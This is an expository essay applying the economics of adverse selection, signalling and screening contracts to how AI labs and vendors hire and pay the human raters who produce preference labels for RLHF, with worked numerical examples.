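# Adverse selection and screening in hiring people to rate AI outputs

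## What labs buy from raters and what they cannot see

Adverse selection arises when one side of a market knows something about quality that the other side cannot see, so an offer open to everyone attracts mostly the people its maker least wants to deal with. Health insurance is the textbook case, since a single premium for everyone appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. Screening is whatever the less informed side does to sort applicants, such as requiring a medical exam before quoting a price.

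Companies that train AI models ("labs") pay people ("raters") to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. Raters usually have some idea of how much they know about a subject, such as organic chemistry, and how carefully they intend to read the answers. The lab has a CV, perhaps a test score, and later the rater's judgments, most of which it cannot check cheaply.

### From one choice to a trained model

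Labs need raters because nobody can write down what makes an answer good in a form a computer could optimise. Comparisons are a workable substitute because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses records of past human preferences to train a model towards answers that people will probably prefer.

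Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short, slightly clumsy and correct. Answer B reads well but never states that the fraction it starts from is in lowest terms, so its final contradiction does not follow. A rater reads both and picks one. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers it, on a scale of five or eight points (eight rules out a tie), but as Lambert notes, labs have commonly reduced even the eight-point scale to a plain "A" or "B" before training. The record of the prompt, the two answers and the choice is a preference label. The label is a relative judgment, so if both proofs had been wrong, the rater would still have had to choose the less wrong one, and the label would still have been useful.

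The lab then uses many thousands of such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives A the score $r_A$ and B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

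With $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, the model's probability that the rater chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, and equal scores always give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the choices raters made. The usual penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training pushes B's score up and A's down.

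Finally, the lab trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, if raters keep choosing proofs like B, the finished model will write more proofs like B.

### Lab, vendor, rater

Labs usually get ratings through a vendor, which recruits and manages the raters and sells their work. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform, are among the largest. Both labs and raters have trouble seeing the whole chain. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that the Dutch nonprofit SOMO traced at least 30 data-work platforms behind Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that raters very often do not know who the final client is.

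In Lambert's account, the lab and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract of around $500,000. The lab expects to discard more of the early batches and hopes that by week four or five the labels are visibly improving its model. Labs buy in a hurry because labels work best when they compare answers from the current family of models, so labs cannot stock up in advance. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The lab therefore has an information problem with the vendor, just as the vendor has one with the rater.

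*Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that many platforms pay by the task, so raters who click faster earn more per hour, regardless of the quality of their ratings. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives raters a reason to stretch out the work. This is presumably why Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, which Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports. In practice, an hourly rate can become close to a piece rate. A freelance communications expert interviewed by bianet worked on a project where the time allowed per task shrank sharply and work that ran over went unpaid.

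Bonuses, the remaining form, tie part of the pay to a measure of quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses two simple versions, one with two levels of pay and one in which pay rises linearly with measured quality. Both depend on measuring quality, which is hard to do well.

Labs once sent simple labelling to wherever labour was cheap, but vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to write test cases, rank answers and check results. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises research by Julián Posada of Yale University, who spent six years interviewing platform workers, most of them in Venezuela. One, a former computing teacher, earned a little over $2 on his first day of labelling images. Scale AI's older platform, Remotasks, ended its hourly programme in Venezuela in 2021 and closed in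 Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024.

Advertised rates differ widely between the two ends of the market. The rates for lawyers, physicists and engineers come from Bloomberg's reporting, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Rater | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Doctor in the United States (Outlier) | up to $180 | Infobae |
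| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Swahili speaker in Tanzania (Outlier) | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog speaker in the Philippines (Outlier) | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

The market for specialist raters has grown quickly. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform, according to PYMNTS. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives a 2026 figure of over $4 million a day, taken from Mercor's own site. In the same article, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. Foody has an interest in saying so, but the rates are consistent with his claim.

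An advertised rate of "up to" some amount is only a maximum. Advertised rates also differ widely between vendors for what looks like the same work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of public listings, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, another vendor. Some of that gap must come from different tasks within one broad category. Still, a lab that knows only that its labels came from "legal experts" knows little about who was willing to do the work at the price offered.

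### Two raters

Two raters, Ruth and Carl, compare the two proofs described earlier. Ruth is conscientious but cannot judge a proof. She reads both answers twice, follows the instructions, and picks B because it is better written. Carl has a mathematics degree and would spot the gap in B within a minute, but he is paid per task and wants to finish, so he clicks at random without reading.

Ruth's problem is hidden skill, which is ability that the rater may know about but the lab does not see before hiring. Carl's problem is hidden effort, meaning the lab cannot observe how much care a rater takes on the job. Economists use the term moral hazard for the trouble that hidden effort causes.

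Carl and Ruth may give the lab the same wrong label on a single item, but their errors have different effects over many items. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who either judges an item properly or flips a coin. Suppose that raters who read properly choose A 73% of the time, as in the example above, and that the labels come from people who flip a coin on 40% of items. A then wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 64% of the time, and the score gap that fits the data falls from 1 to about 0.57. A is still ahead, and the lab can estimate the smaller gap more precisely by buying more labels. If most of the raters are like Ruth, B is ahead, and more labels only strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking.

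Ruth and Carl therefore need different remedies. A bonus for accuracy does little for Ruth's labels, because she is already trying and cannot learn to judge proofs between one task and the next. A test before hiring would have caught her. Carl would easily pass that test, since he would read the proofs while the job depended on it. Checks during the work might change his behaviour. For example, the lab could mix in unmarked golden questions (items with known answers) and make pay or further work depend on the results. A lab that sees only a low agreement rate with its experts, and cannot tell which of the two it has hired, can easily spend its money on the wrong remedy.

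Hidden skill also affects who applies. Suppose the job pays everyone $40 an hour. Ruth accepts because her outside option, the best she could get elsewhere, is $25. A good mathematician who can earn $90 tutoring turns it down. If the lab responds to disappointing labels by cutting the rate, it loses the next most able people too, and in the extreme case this repeats until only the weakest remain.

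The two problems overlap somewhat. A contract that pays only for accurate labels will make Carl more attentive and will also put off Ruth if she knows her limits, and an exhausted expert can look just like someone with no expertise. Liu and colleagues name both exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor labels, but in their model of pay the rater chooses a level of quality, and higher quality takes more effort. That fits Carl well but leaves out Ruth, so a bonus scheme that works in the model may not work on her.

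Hiring people with credentials mostly addresses the problem that labs can't see raters' skill. A medical licence is decent evidence that someone can judge a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they read the one they were asked to rate. Hiring specialists may even reduce effort, which labs also can't see, because specialists have better uses for their time. Mercor's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint republished, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

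### Why a preference label is hard to check

Paying people to label data is much older than RLHF, and buyers of image labels also dealt with workers like Ruth and Carl. But whether a photograph contains a bicycle has a clear answer, so a buyer can check workers by mixing in photographs it has already labelled, or give the same photograph to five people and trust the majority.

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons of answers typically have no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different things. In the standard model of the data, each label is one draw from a population, and the quantity of interest is the share of that population who would prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A in a pair of condolence letters, two honest, attentive raters will agree with each other 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Carl, clicking at random, agrees with anybody 50% of the time, so agreement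 on this pair is almost useless for telling him from a good rater. If 90% prefer A, two honest raters agree 82% of the time, and agreement is more informative. Liu and colleagues also cite work that puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, but some of that could be honest disagreement.

The lab also cannot wait and judge raters by the resulting model, because training mixes the labels of many raters and the lab evaluates the result on dozens of metrics. Liu and colleagues call downstream performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy" proxy for any one rater's effort. In Lambert's six-week contract, the lab might learn by week five that the batches are not helping, but it would not learn that Carl's labels were the reason.

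Some comparisons, such as the one between the two proofs, have right answers. In parts of mathematics, and wherever an instruction can be verified mechanically ("start each sentence with the letter g"), labs can build preference pairs without a rater by pairing an answer that passes the check with one that fails. The work left for people therefore tends to be the hardest to verify. Some of it no longer involves comparing answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes Mercor contractors writing rubrics, scoring guides that labs use to teach models and grade their answers. A mistake in a rubric affects every answer it grades, so hidden skill probably matters more in writing rubrics than in any single label.

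Outsiders can study how labs hire and screen raters only indirectly. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Economic theory can be used to work out when an offer drives good raters away and when a contract separates good raters from bad ones, under assumptions about what each side knows. Controlled experiments vary pay, tests or the quality of labels and measure the effects, often with tasks simpler than judging a proof. Labs and vendors publish some of their practices, though vendors' accounts of their standards also serve as advertising. Case reports and surveys from journalists, courts and raters can establish that screening failed somewhere, but seldom how often.

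## Theory: how hidden skill drives good raters away and how contracts can sort them

The standard model of hidden quality is about used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a new car loses so much of its price the moment it leaves the showroom. He argued that an owner gradually learns whether the car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. The owner of a good car cannot sell it for what it is worth, and so keeps it. Most used cars for sale are therefore lemons, and buyers pay less for them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize for George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, called the article probably the most important single work in the economics of information.

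### One rate for everybody

Suppose an hour of a skilled rater's labels is worth $60 to a lab, and she could earn $40 an hour elsewhere. An unskilled rater's hour is worth $20 to the lab, and she could earn $12 elsewhere. Four in ten raters are skilled. Each rater knows whether she is skilled, but the lab cannot tell. If everyone took the job, the average hour would be worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = $36, so the lab can pay at most $36 without losing money. Skilled raters turn that down because they can earn more elsewhere. Only unskilled raters remain, and because their hours are worth $20 to the lab, the rate drops to between $12 and $20.

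The lab would pay a skilled rater $50 if it could be sure she was skilled, and she would accept. Because it can't be sure, the trade doesn't happen, even though nobody has made a mistake. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

The outcome depends heavily on the share of skilled raters. If half are skilled, the average hour is worth $40 and one rate can keep everybody. If 49% are, it is worth $39.60 and all the skilled raters leave at once. Real outside options are more spread out, which makes the unravelling gradual but can also take it further. In Akerlof's example, cars range in quality from worthless upwards, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. The same reasoning applies to raters whose outside options are spread evenly from $0 to $80 an hour and whose labels are worth 50% more than their outside options. A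 rate of $40 an hour attracts everyone with an outside option below $40. Their outside options average $20, so their labels are worth an average of $30 an hour and the lab loses $10. If the lab cuts the rate to $30, the labels are worth $22.50. Whatever the rate, the lab gets back at most three quarters of what it pays, so it hires nobody, even though each rater would be worth hiring at a rate set for her individually.

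A lab knows more about applicants than the model assumes, since it at least sees a CV and often a test score. The model also assumes that better sellers always demand higher prices, but among raters skill is only loosely linked to the pay they will accept. Skilled people with poor local options, like the Venezuelan computing teacher who took up image labelling, may stay at rates that an American lawyer would refuse. Where a vendor recruits many such people, a low rate harms quality less than the example implies.

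Akerlof also describes how guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas arise to counter the problem. He singles out merchants, who are skilled at telling good wares from bad and can keep up to the whole gap between what sellers ask and what buyers would pay. Vendors do roughly the same job. A vendor that could pick out the skilled raters in the example could pay them $45 and charge the lab $55. But a brand protects customers mainly because they can buy less next time, and this threat is weak when the lab needs weeks to learn whether a vendor's labels are any good, as in Lambert's account.

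### Anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid online tasks, is closer to the used-car market than specialist rating is. Its workers are anonymous and earn piece rates. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that its design drives good workers away (summarised in Giberson 2011). Because workers have no public reputation, employers cannot tell who will do good work, so the price settles at a level that suits average work. The best workers leave because that price is too low for them, which lowers the average further.

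*Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), a post on Ipeirotis's blog Behind the Enemy Lines, gives a numerical example of the argument. When several workers answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides, nine workers who are each right 75% of the time are about as reliable as one who is right 95% of the time, and 13 workers at 80% match one at 99%. Suppose the going wage is $1 an hour and most workers are right 80% of the time. An established employer that has already found the 99% workers can pay one of them $4 an hour, while a newcomer has to pay 13 ordinary workers a total of $13 for the same reliability.

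The newcomer cannot fix this by paying more. If it offers everyone $4, the 80% workers apply as well. Since it can't tell workers apart, it still needs 13 people on each question, which now costs $52. This may partly explain why research on crowdsourcing had found that higher pay did not bring better work, a pattern that Kingsley, Gray and Suri call peculiar in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*.

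In this version, many good workers stay with whichever employer tested them first, at wages well above the market wage but well below what their accuracy is worth. They also pay for the testing, because each new employer starts them at the bottom rate until they prove themselves again. A vendor with years of private records on its raters has the same advantage over a new vendor, so it has little reason to let raters take those records elsewhere.

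Ipeirotis's exchange rates between weak and strong workers assume that people make their mistakes independently, but on hard comparisons raters often make the same mistakes. Thirteen raters like Ruth would all wrongly pick the better-written proof, so a majority vote would not correct the error. On such items, one skilled rater is worth more than any number of unskilled ones.

### Contracts that only the skilled want

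A lab that cannot see raters' skill can still write an offer that pays off only for skilled raters. The idea comes from insurance. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), insurers cannot tell accident-prone customers from careful ones, although the customers themselves know. The insurers offer a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Careful customers take the partial cover because they will probably never need the rest, and accident-prone customers take the full cover, so each customer's choice reveals their risk.

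For raters, the equivalent of partial insurance cover is pay that depends on results. Suppose the lab replaces a flat $36 an hour with $5 an hour plus a $37 bonus if the rater gets at least 16 of that hour's 20 golden questions right. A skilled rater, who is right on 90% of such questions, earns the bonus 95.7% of the time, so she expects 5 + 0.957 × 37, or about $40.40, slightly more than her $40 outside option. An unskilled rater, who is right on 60%, earns the bonus 5.1% of the time and expects about $6.90, so she keeps her $12 job, and the lab has sorted the two without testing anyone in advance.

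The contract also deals with hidden effort. A skilled rater who clicks at random is right half the time and scores at least 16 out of 20 in about six of every thousand hours, so she expects about $5.20 an hour. Reading the answers is worth $35 an hour to her.

If the unskilled rater believes she is right 85% of the time, she expects to earn the bonus in 83% of hours and make $35.70, so she applies. A much smaller error can have the same effect: a rater whose true accuracy is 60% but who believes it is 69% expects about $12.70 and prefers this job to the $12 one. A skilled rater who underestimates her accuracy at 88% expects $38.90 and stays away. The contract sorts people by what they believe about their skill, so it works as intended only if those beliefs are about right.

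Rothschild and Stiglitz saw this objection and showed that their analysis holds even if individuals misjudge their own risk, as long as beliefs are unbiased, meaning that people who put their accident risk at 10% have an average risk of 10%. Likewise, raters who think they are 85% accurate may include some at 80% and some at 90%, as long as the group averages 85%. The sorting would fail if such a group averaged 60%. Rothschild and Stiglitz call unbiasedness a reasonable assumption and ask what a more attractive alternative would be. It may be reasonable for accident risk, but this is much less obvious for the ability to judge an unfamiliar kind of answer, and experiments on how well raters know their own accuracy are needed to settle the question.

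An overconfident rater may eventually discover her mistake. If the lab pays by the hour and reports the results, she will earn $5 in about 19 hours out of 20 and will probably quit. The lab will also see her golden-question scores and can discard her labels, whereas an insurer cannot undo an accident it has already paid for. Overconfident applicants therefore cost the lab more on short projects, where people leave before they or the lab have learned much, than on long ones.

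The bonus also exposes skilled raters to risk. In about one hour in 23, a skilled and careful rater still gets only $5. If she dislikes risk, an expected gain of 40 cents over her outside option will not attract her, so the lab must pay more or count golden questions over a whole week instead of an hour. Rothschild and Stiglitz reach the equivalent result for insurance. Careful customers get less cover than they want, purely because accident-prone customers are in the market, and those customers gain nothing from it.

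Competition between labs can also undo the sorting. Suppose 95% of raters are skilled and rival labs have bid up the bonus contract until a skilled rater expects the full $60 an hour. The average rater's hour is then worth $58, so another lab can offer a flat $57, which a rater who dislikes risk may well prefer, and still make a dollar. But then a third lab can replace a little of the flat pay with a bonus and attract only the skilled raters, leaving the flat-rate lab with the rest. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that such a market may have no stable set of contracts, and that this happens when low-skill types are few or when high-skill types dislike risk enough. In the insurance market, however, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko find that a stable outcome always exists once insurers and customers choose what to reveal about existing contracts.

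### Credentials and unpaid tests

Raters can also move first and show their skill. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when that is informative, using an example in which education teaches nothing. Half the workers are less able and worth 1 to an employer, and the other half are more able and worth 2. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5, in money or effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who gets 1.5 units nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she would get without it. A more able worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 she would get without it. So only the more able workers get the education, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are better.

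Education works as a signal only because it is easier for abler people to get. Spence notes that this requirement is specific to the job, since a signal can be easier to get for people with one ability but not for people with another. A mathematics degree is a fair signal that someone can judge proofs but a weak signal that they can judge condolence letters. A writing sample used to be harder for a poor writer to produce than for a good one, but now that anyone can have a chatbot write it, the effort is about the same for both.

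Signals can also be wasteful. In the example, any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers equally well, and a higher one only wastes more effort. Without any education, everybody would earn the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off. Spence also describes stable cases in which everyone meets a requirement that conveys nothing, because the employer assumes that anyone without it is less able and never hires such a person to find out. A lab that recruits only people with doctorates could be in that position. It would have no records on raters without one, so it would never see evidence against its rule. Spence's employer also learns how productive each worker it hires is, but a lab can do this only if it checks raters individually.

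Unpaid entry tests can backfire if they fail Spence's condition that passing must cost skilled raters less than unskilled ones. Two hours of testing cost the skilled rater in the running example $80 in lost earnings and the unskilled one $24. If the test separates the two groups as well as the golden questions above and applicants may retry, a pass costs the skilled rater about $84 on average and the unskilled one about $471, so the test mainly discourages unskilled raters. With a blunter test, which 90% of the skilled and 50% of the unskilled pass, a pass costs $89 and $48 respectively, so the unpaid hours discourage skilled raters more. Paying applicants for their time on the test removes most of this problem.

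### When better pay brings worse raters

The examples so far give every skilled rater the same outside option. *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) lets outside options vary within each group, which undermines the intuitive advice to pay more to attract better people.

In their model, a firm announces a number of identical openings and a pay scheme. Workers know whether they are skilled or unskilled. Skilled workers find it easier to work hard, and their outside options are on the whole at least as good as those of unskilled workers. Each worker applies if the job, after allowing for the effort it takes, is worth at least as much as her outside option. The firm gives applicants an imperfect test that skilled people are more likely to pass, then hires at random among those who pass. Hired workers decide how hard to work, which the firm cannot see. The model therefore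 has both hidden skill and hidden effort, unlike the lemons model.

Write N for the number of applicants of each kind and r for their chance of passing, with s for skilled and u for unskilled. The skilled share of the people hired is

$$q = \frac{r_s N_s}{r_s N_s + r_u N_u}$$

Changing the pay changes the two N's but not the r's, so q rises exactly when the number of skilled applicants grows by a larger percentage than the number of unskilled ones. Neither the accuracy of the test nor the number of skilled people in the population affects the direction of the change.

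Raising piece rates can reduce the skilled share of applicants, even when skilled raters gain more from the raise. Suppose outside options in both groups are spread evenly between $10 and $110 an hour, and the lab pays purely by results, so that a skilled rater expects $40 an hour and an unskilled one $20. Then 30% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled apply. If the lab raises all its piece rates by 10%, the skilled expect $44 and the unskilled $22. The skilled gain twice as much, but their applications rise only from 30% to 34%, a 13% increase, while those of the unskilled rise from 10% to 12%, a 20% increase. Adding a flat $5 an hour to the original rates would worsen the mix further, raising skilled applications by a sixth and unskilled ones by half. Because a larger share of the skilled already applied, a given increase in expected pay raises their applications by a smaller percentage.

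Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that for any small change in pay that leaves both groups better off, some pattern of outside options would make the mix worse, even if the skilled gain more. The only changes certain to improve the mix are those that make the job better for the skilled and worse for the unskilled. Replacing a flat $36 with the $5 plus $37 contract does so, since it moves the skilled from $36 to $40.40 and the unskilled to $6.90. But cutting base pay and raising the bonus doesn't always have this effect. If raters dislike risk, or if luck plays a large part in the score, it can put off the skilled as well. Firms also hesitate to cut anyone's pay. Safelite, an American windshield repairer known for its switch to piece rates, planned to lower its wage floor by 30% but kept it unchanged, fearing resignations and a union.

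In the lemons example, every skilled rater needs exactly $40 to take the job, so raising the rate from $36 to $40 attracts all of them at once. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2025), an earlier version of the same work, finds that steeper pay always helps when skilled raters respond to an extra dollar at least as strongly, in percentage terms, as unskilled raters do. That is plausible for specialists whose alternatives cluster just above the current offer, such as doctors who can all get about the same hourly fee for locum work. It is less plausible for general rating work open to anyone with a laptop, where a higher rate would attract many more people.

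Since labs seldom know anybody's outside option, the most useful part of the model is a test that does not require it. Let A be the pass rate. Then

$$q = \frac{r_s}{r_s - r_u} \times \frac{A - r_u}{A}$$

and q rises whenever A does. If the lab changes its pay and a larger share of applicants passes the same test, the mix has improved. If a smaller share passes, it has worsened.

Suppose an entry test has the same pass probabilities as the golden-question contract, 95.7% for the skilled and 5.1% for the unskilled. At the old pay rate, 400 skilled and 600 unskilled people apply, and about 383 and 31 of them pass, or 41% overall. At a higher pay rate, 500 skilled and 900 unskilled people apply, and about 478 and 46 pass, or 37%. The lower pass rate shows that the raise attracted disproportionately many unskilled applicants, and the lab can see this before the new hires rate anything.

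| | Old rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants | 400 | 500 |
| Unskilled applicants | 600 | 900 |
| Pass rate, sharp test | 41% | 37% |
| Skilled share of those who pass, sharp test | 93% | 91% |
| Pass rate, blunt test | 66% | 64% |
| Skilled share of those who pass, blunt test | 55% | 50% |

The rows for the blunt test use the earlier pass probabilities of 90% and 50%. The mix worsens under both tests, but the change under the sharp test is small enough to ignore, so a lab with a good entry test doesn't need to worry much about who applies.

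A worse mix may even be worth accepting. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis assume a fixed number of openings and enough people passing to fill them, so only the share of skilled hires matters. If labs want several times as many experts as vendors can find, as Mercor's chief executive maintains, a vendor would rather have 478 skilled raters and 46 duds than 383 and 31. A steeper bonus may also be worth its cost because raters work harder, even if it slightly worsens the mix. The pass rate measures only the effect on who gets hired.

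The test assumes that a change in pay doesn't affect each group's chance of passing, which is a bigger problem for raters than for windshield fitters. Higher pay gives applicants more reason to buy the answers or have an AI take the test. Suppose that after the raise the unskilled pass 15% of the time instead of 5.1%. Then 478 skilled and 135 unskilled applicants pass. The pass rate rises from 41% to 44%, but the skilled share of those who pass falls from 93% to 78%. A lab watching only the pass rate would wrongly think the raise had improved its hiring. It can trust the pass rate only if it keeps its questions secret and changes them often.

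### Experts who can bluff

All of these contracts rely on the unskilled doing badly when their pay depends on results. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, describe a setting in which someone who knows nothing does not do badly. A decision maker, Alice, wants to know how likely an event is. Bob either knows the probability almost exactly or knows nothing about it. Alice offers a contract under which Bob names a probability, and money changes hands once the outcome is known. She wants the informed Bob to accept and the ignorant Bob to refuse. The assumptions favour her. The informed Bob always tells the truth, and the ignorant Bob is so cautious that he accepts only if he expects to come out ahead whatever the true probability is.

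She still cannot do it. In one of their own contracts, a stated probability below 50% pays well if the event does not happen and costs Bob money if it does, and a stated probability of 50% or more does the reverse. An ignorant Bob who says 49% gains about $1.34 or loses about $1.14. If he says 50%, he gains about $1.35 or loses about $1.15. He would refuse to gamble on either figure alone. But if he tosses a coin to choose between them, he can expect to gain about ten cents whether or not the event happens, without having learned anything about it.

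Olszewski and Sandroni prove that some such mixture exists for every contract that the informed Bob would accept at every probability. They treat the choice as a game between Bob and nature. Whatever probability nature picks, Bob comes out ahead if he names it. A classic theorem about such games then guarantees that a single random mixture of replies leaves him ahead whatever nature picks. The result also holds when Alice observes many events in sequence, as long as payments have a limit.

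This result depends heavily on the condition that an expert accepts the contract at every probability, so it doesn't rule out paying raters on results. The condition requires Alice to make the contract worthwhile even for an expert who thinks the odds are even, and that opinion is worth little to her. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) shows that Alice can screen out the ignorant if she needs to attract only experts whose knowledge would help her decide, and the probabilities they might report are restricted accordingly.

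Golden questions with clear answers meet that restriction, because a skilled rater is nearly always right on well over 50% of them. If a rater gains $1 for each right answer and loses $2 for each wrong one, someone who is right 90% of the time expects to gain 70 cents a question. Someone who knows nothing and answers by tossing a coin expects to lose 50 cents a question, and no other way of guessing guarantees a better average.

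Expertise doesn't help on comparisons where readers split evenly. If the job is to predict which of two condolence letters a randomly chosen reader would prefer, an expert can then do no better than a coin flip, so she also expects to lose 50 cents. She can accept some such pairs, because she signs up before she sees the items and cares only about her average pay. But once they make up more than about 58% of the work, she expects to lose money overall, and a contract harsh enough to keep out uninformed raters keeps her out too.

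## Theory: measuring a rater when there is no right answer, and paying on the measure

The contracts in the last section base raters' pay on golden questions, which need clear answers. Many of the ratings labs buy, such as comparisons of condolence letters, have no clear answer. Liu and colleagues, whose coin-flipping rater appeared in the first section, work out how a lab can still estimate a rater's care and how it should base pay on that estimate.

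### Checking a rater against an expert

In this model, η (eta) is the probability that a rater judges a pair of answers carefully instead of flipping a coin. If a share $p$ of the population would prefer the first answer, a careful rater picks it with probability $p$. The lab wants to know η but cannot observe it.

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count the matches. Suppose the expert picks the first answer with probability $p_e$. A careful rater matches the expert when both pick the first answer or both pick the second, which has probability $p\,p_e + (1-p)(1-p_e)$. A coin flip matches half the time. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives

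$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The number $c$ is large when a match on this pair is informative. If 90% of people prefer the first answer and the expert picks it with 90% probability, $c$ is 0.64. If both figures are 60%, $c$ is 0.04. If the expert leans the opposite way from the public, $c$ is negative. The average of $c$ over all the pairs the expert checks is $\bar c$ ("c-bar"), so the rater's expected agreement rate is $(1 + \bar c\,\eta)/2$.

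When $\bar c$ = 0.3, about the value the lab would get if 77% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. The agreement rates of all raters between these extremes fall within a range of 15 percentage points.

### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which the lab mixes some pairs into the work twice and compares the rater's two labels. They write δ (delta) for how unsteady a careful rater is: her two labels differ with probability δ/2. At δ = 0 she never changes her mind, and at δ = 1 her second label is no better than a guess. When she is careless, the labels match half the time. Her self-consistency is therefore

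$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a perfectly careful rater is consistent 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, which leaves a range of 45 percentage points for telling raters apart.

The wider range makes a large difference to the number of checks. As an illustration with invented values, suppose a lab wants to tell a rater with η = 0.95 from one with η = 0.80, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the match rates it expects from the two raters, the standard formula for the number of checks is

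$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} + \sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}\right)}{q_1 - q_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. With expert checks and $\bar c$ = 0.3, the match rates are 64.25% and 62%, and the lab needs about 5,000 checks per rater. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, the rates are 92.75% and 86%, and it needs about 220.

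| Check | Assumed value | Checks needed per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, ordinary pairs | $\bar c$ = 0.3 | about 5,000 |
| Expert, pairs on which 95% of people agree | $\bar c$ = 0.81 | about 360 |
| Repeated pairs, steady rater | δ = 0.1 | about 220 |
| Repeated pairs, unsteady rater | δ = 0.4 | about 960 |

The lab can afford expert checks if it picks only pairs with an obvious winner, and golden questions are the extreme case. But a rater may be careful on easy pairs and guess on hard ones. In the model, her η is the same on every pair, which excludes this possibility.

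The advantage of repeated pairs depends on δ, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. They use 0.02 in their main simulations of pay and try values up to 0.20. Repeats beat expert checks whenever 1 − δ exceeds $\bar c$, which seems likely if people have settled opinions. If a careful rater decided afresh each time she saw a close pair, she would contradict herself as often as two strangers disagree, and the advantage would vanish. A rater who remembers the pair can look consistent by repeating her old label without reading anything.

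The formula also assumes that the rater decides once whether to be careful with both copies of a pair. If she decides separately each time, the two labels carry information only when she was careful both times, and η² replaces η. A lab using the published formula would then score a rater who is careful 90% of the time at 81%, close to the 80% at which raters face a penalty in one of the paper's examples.

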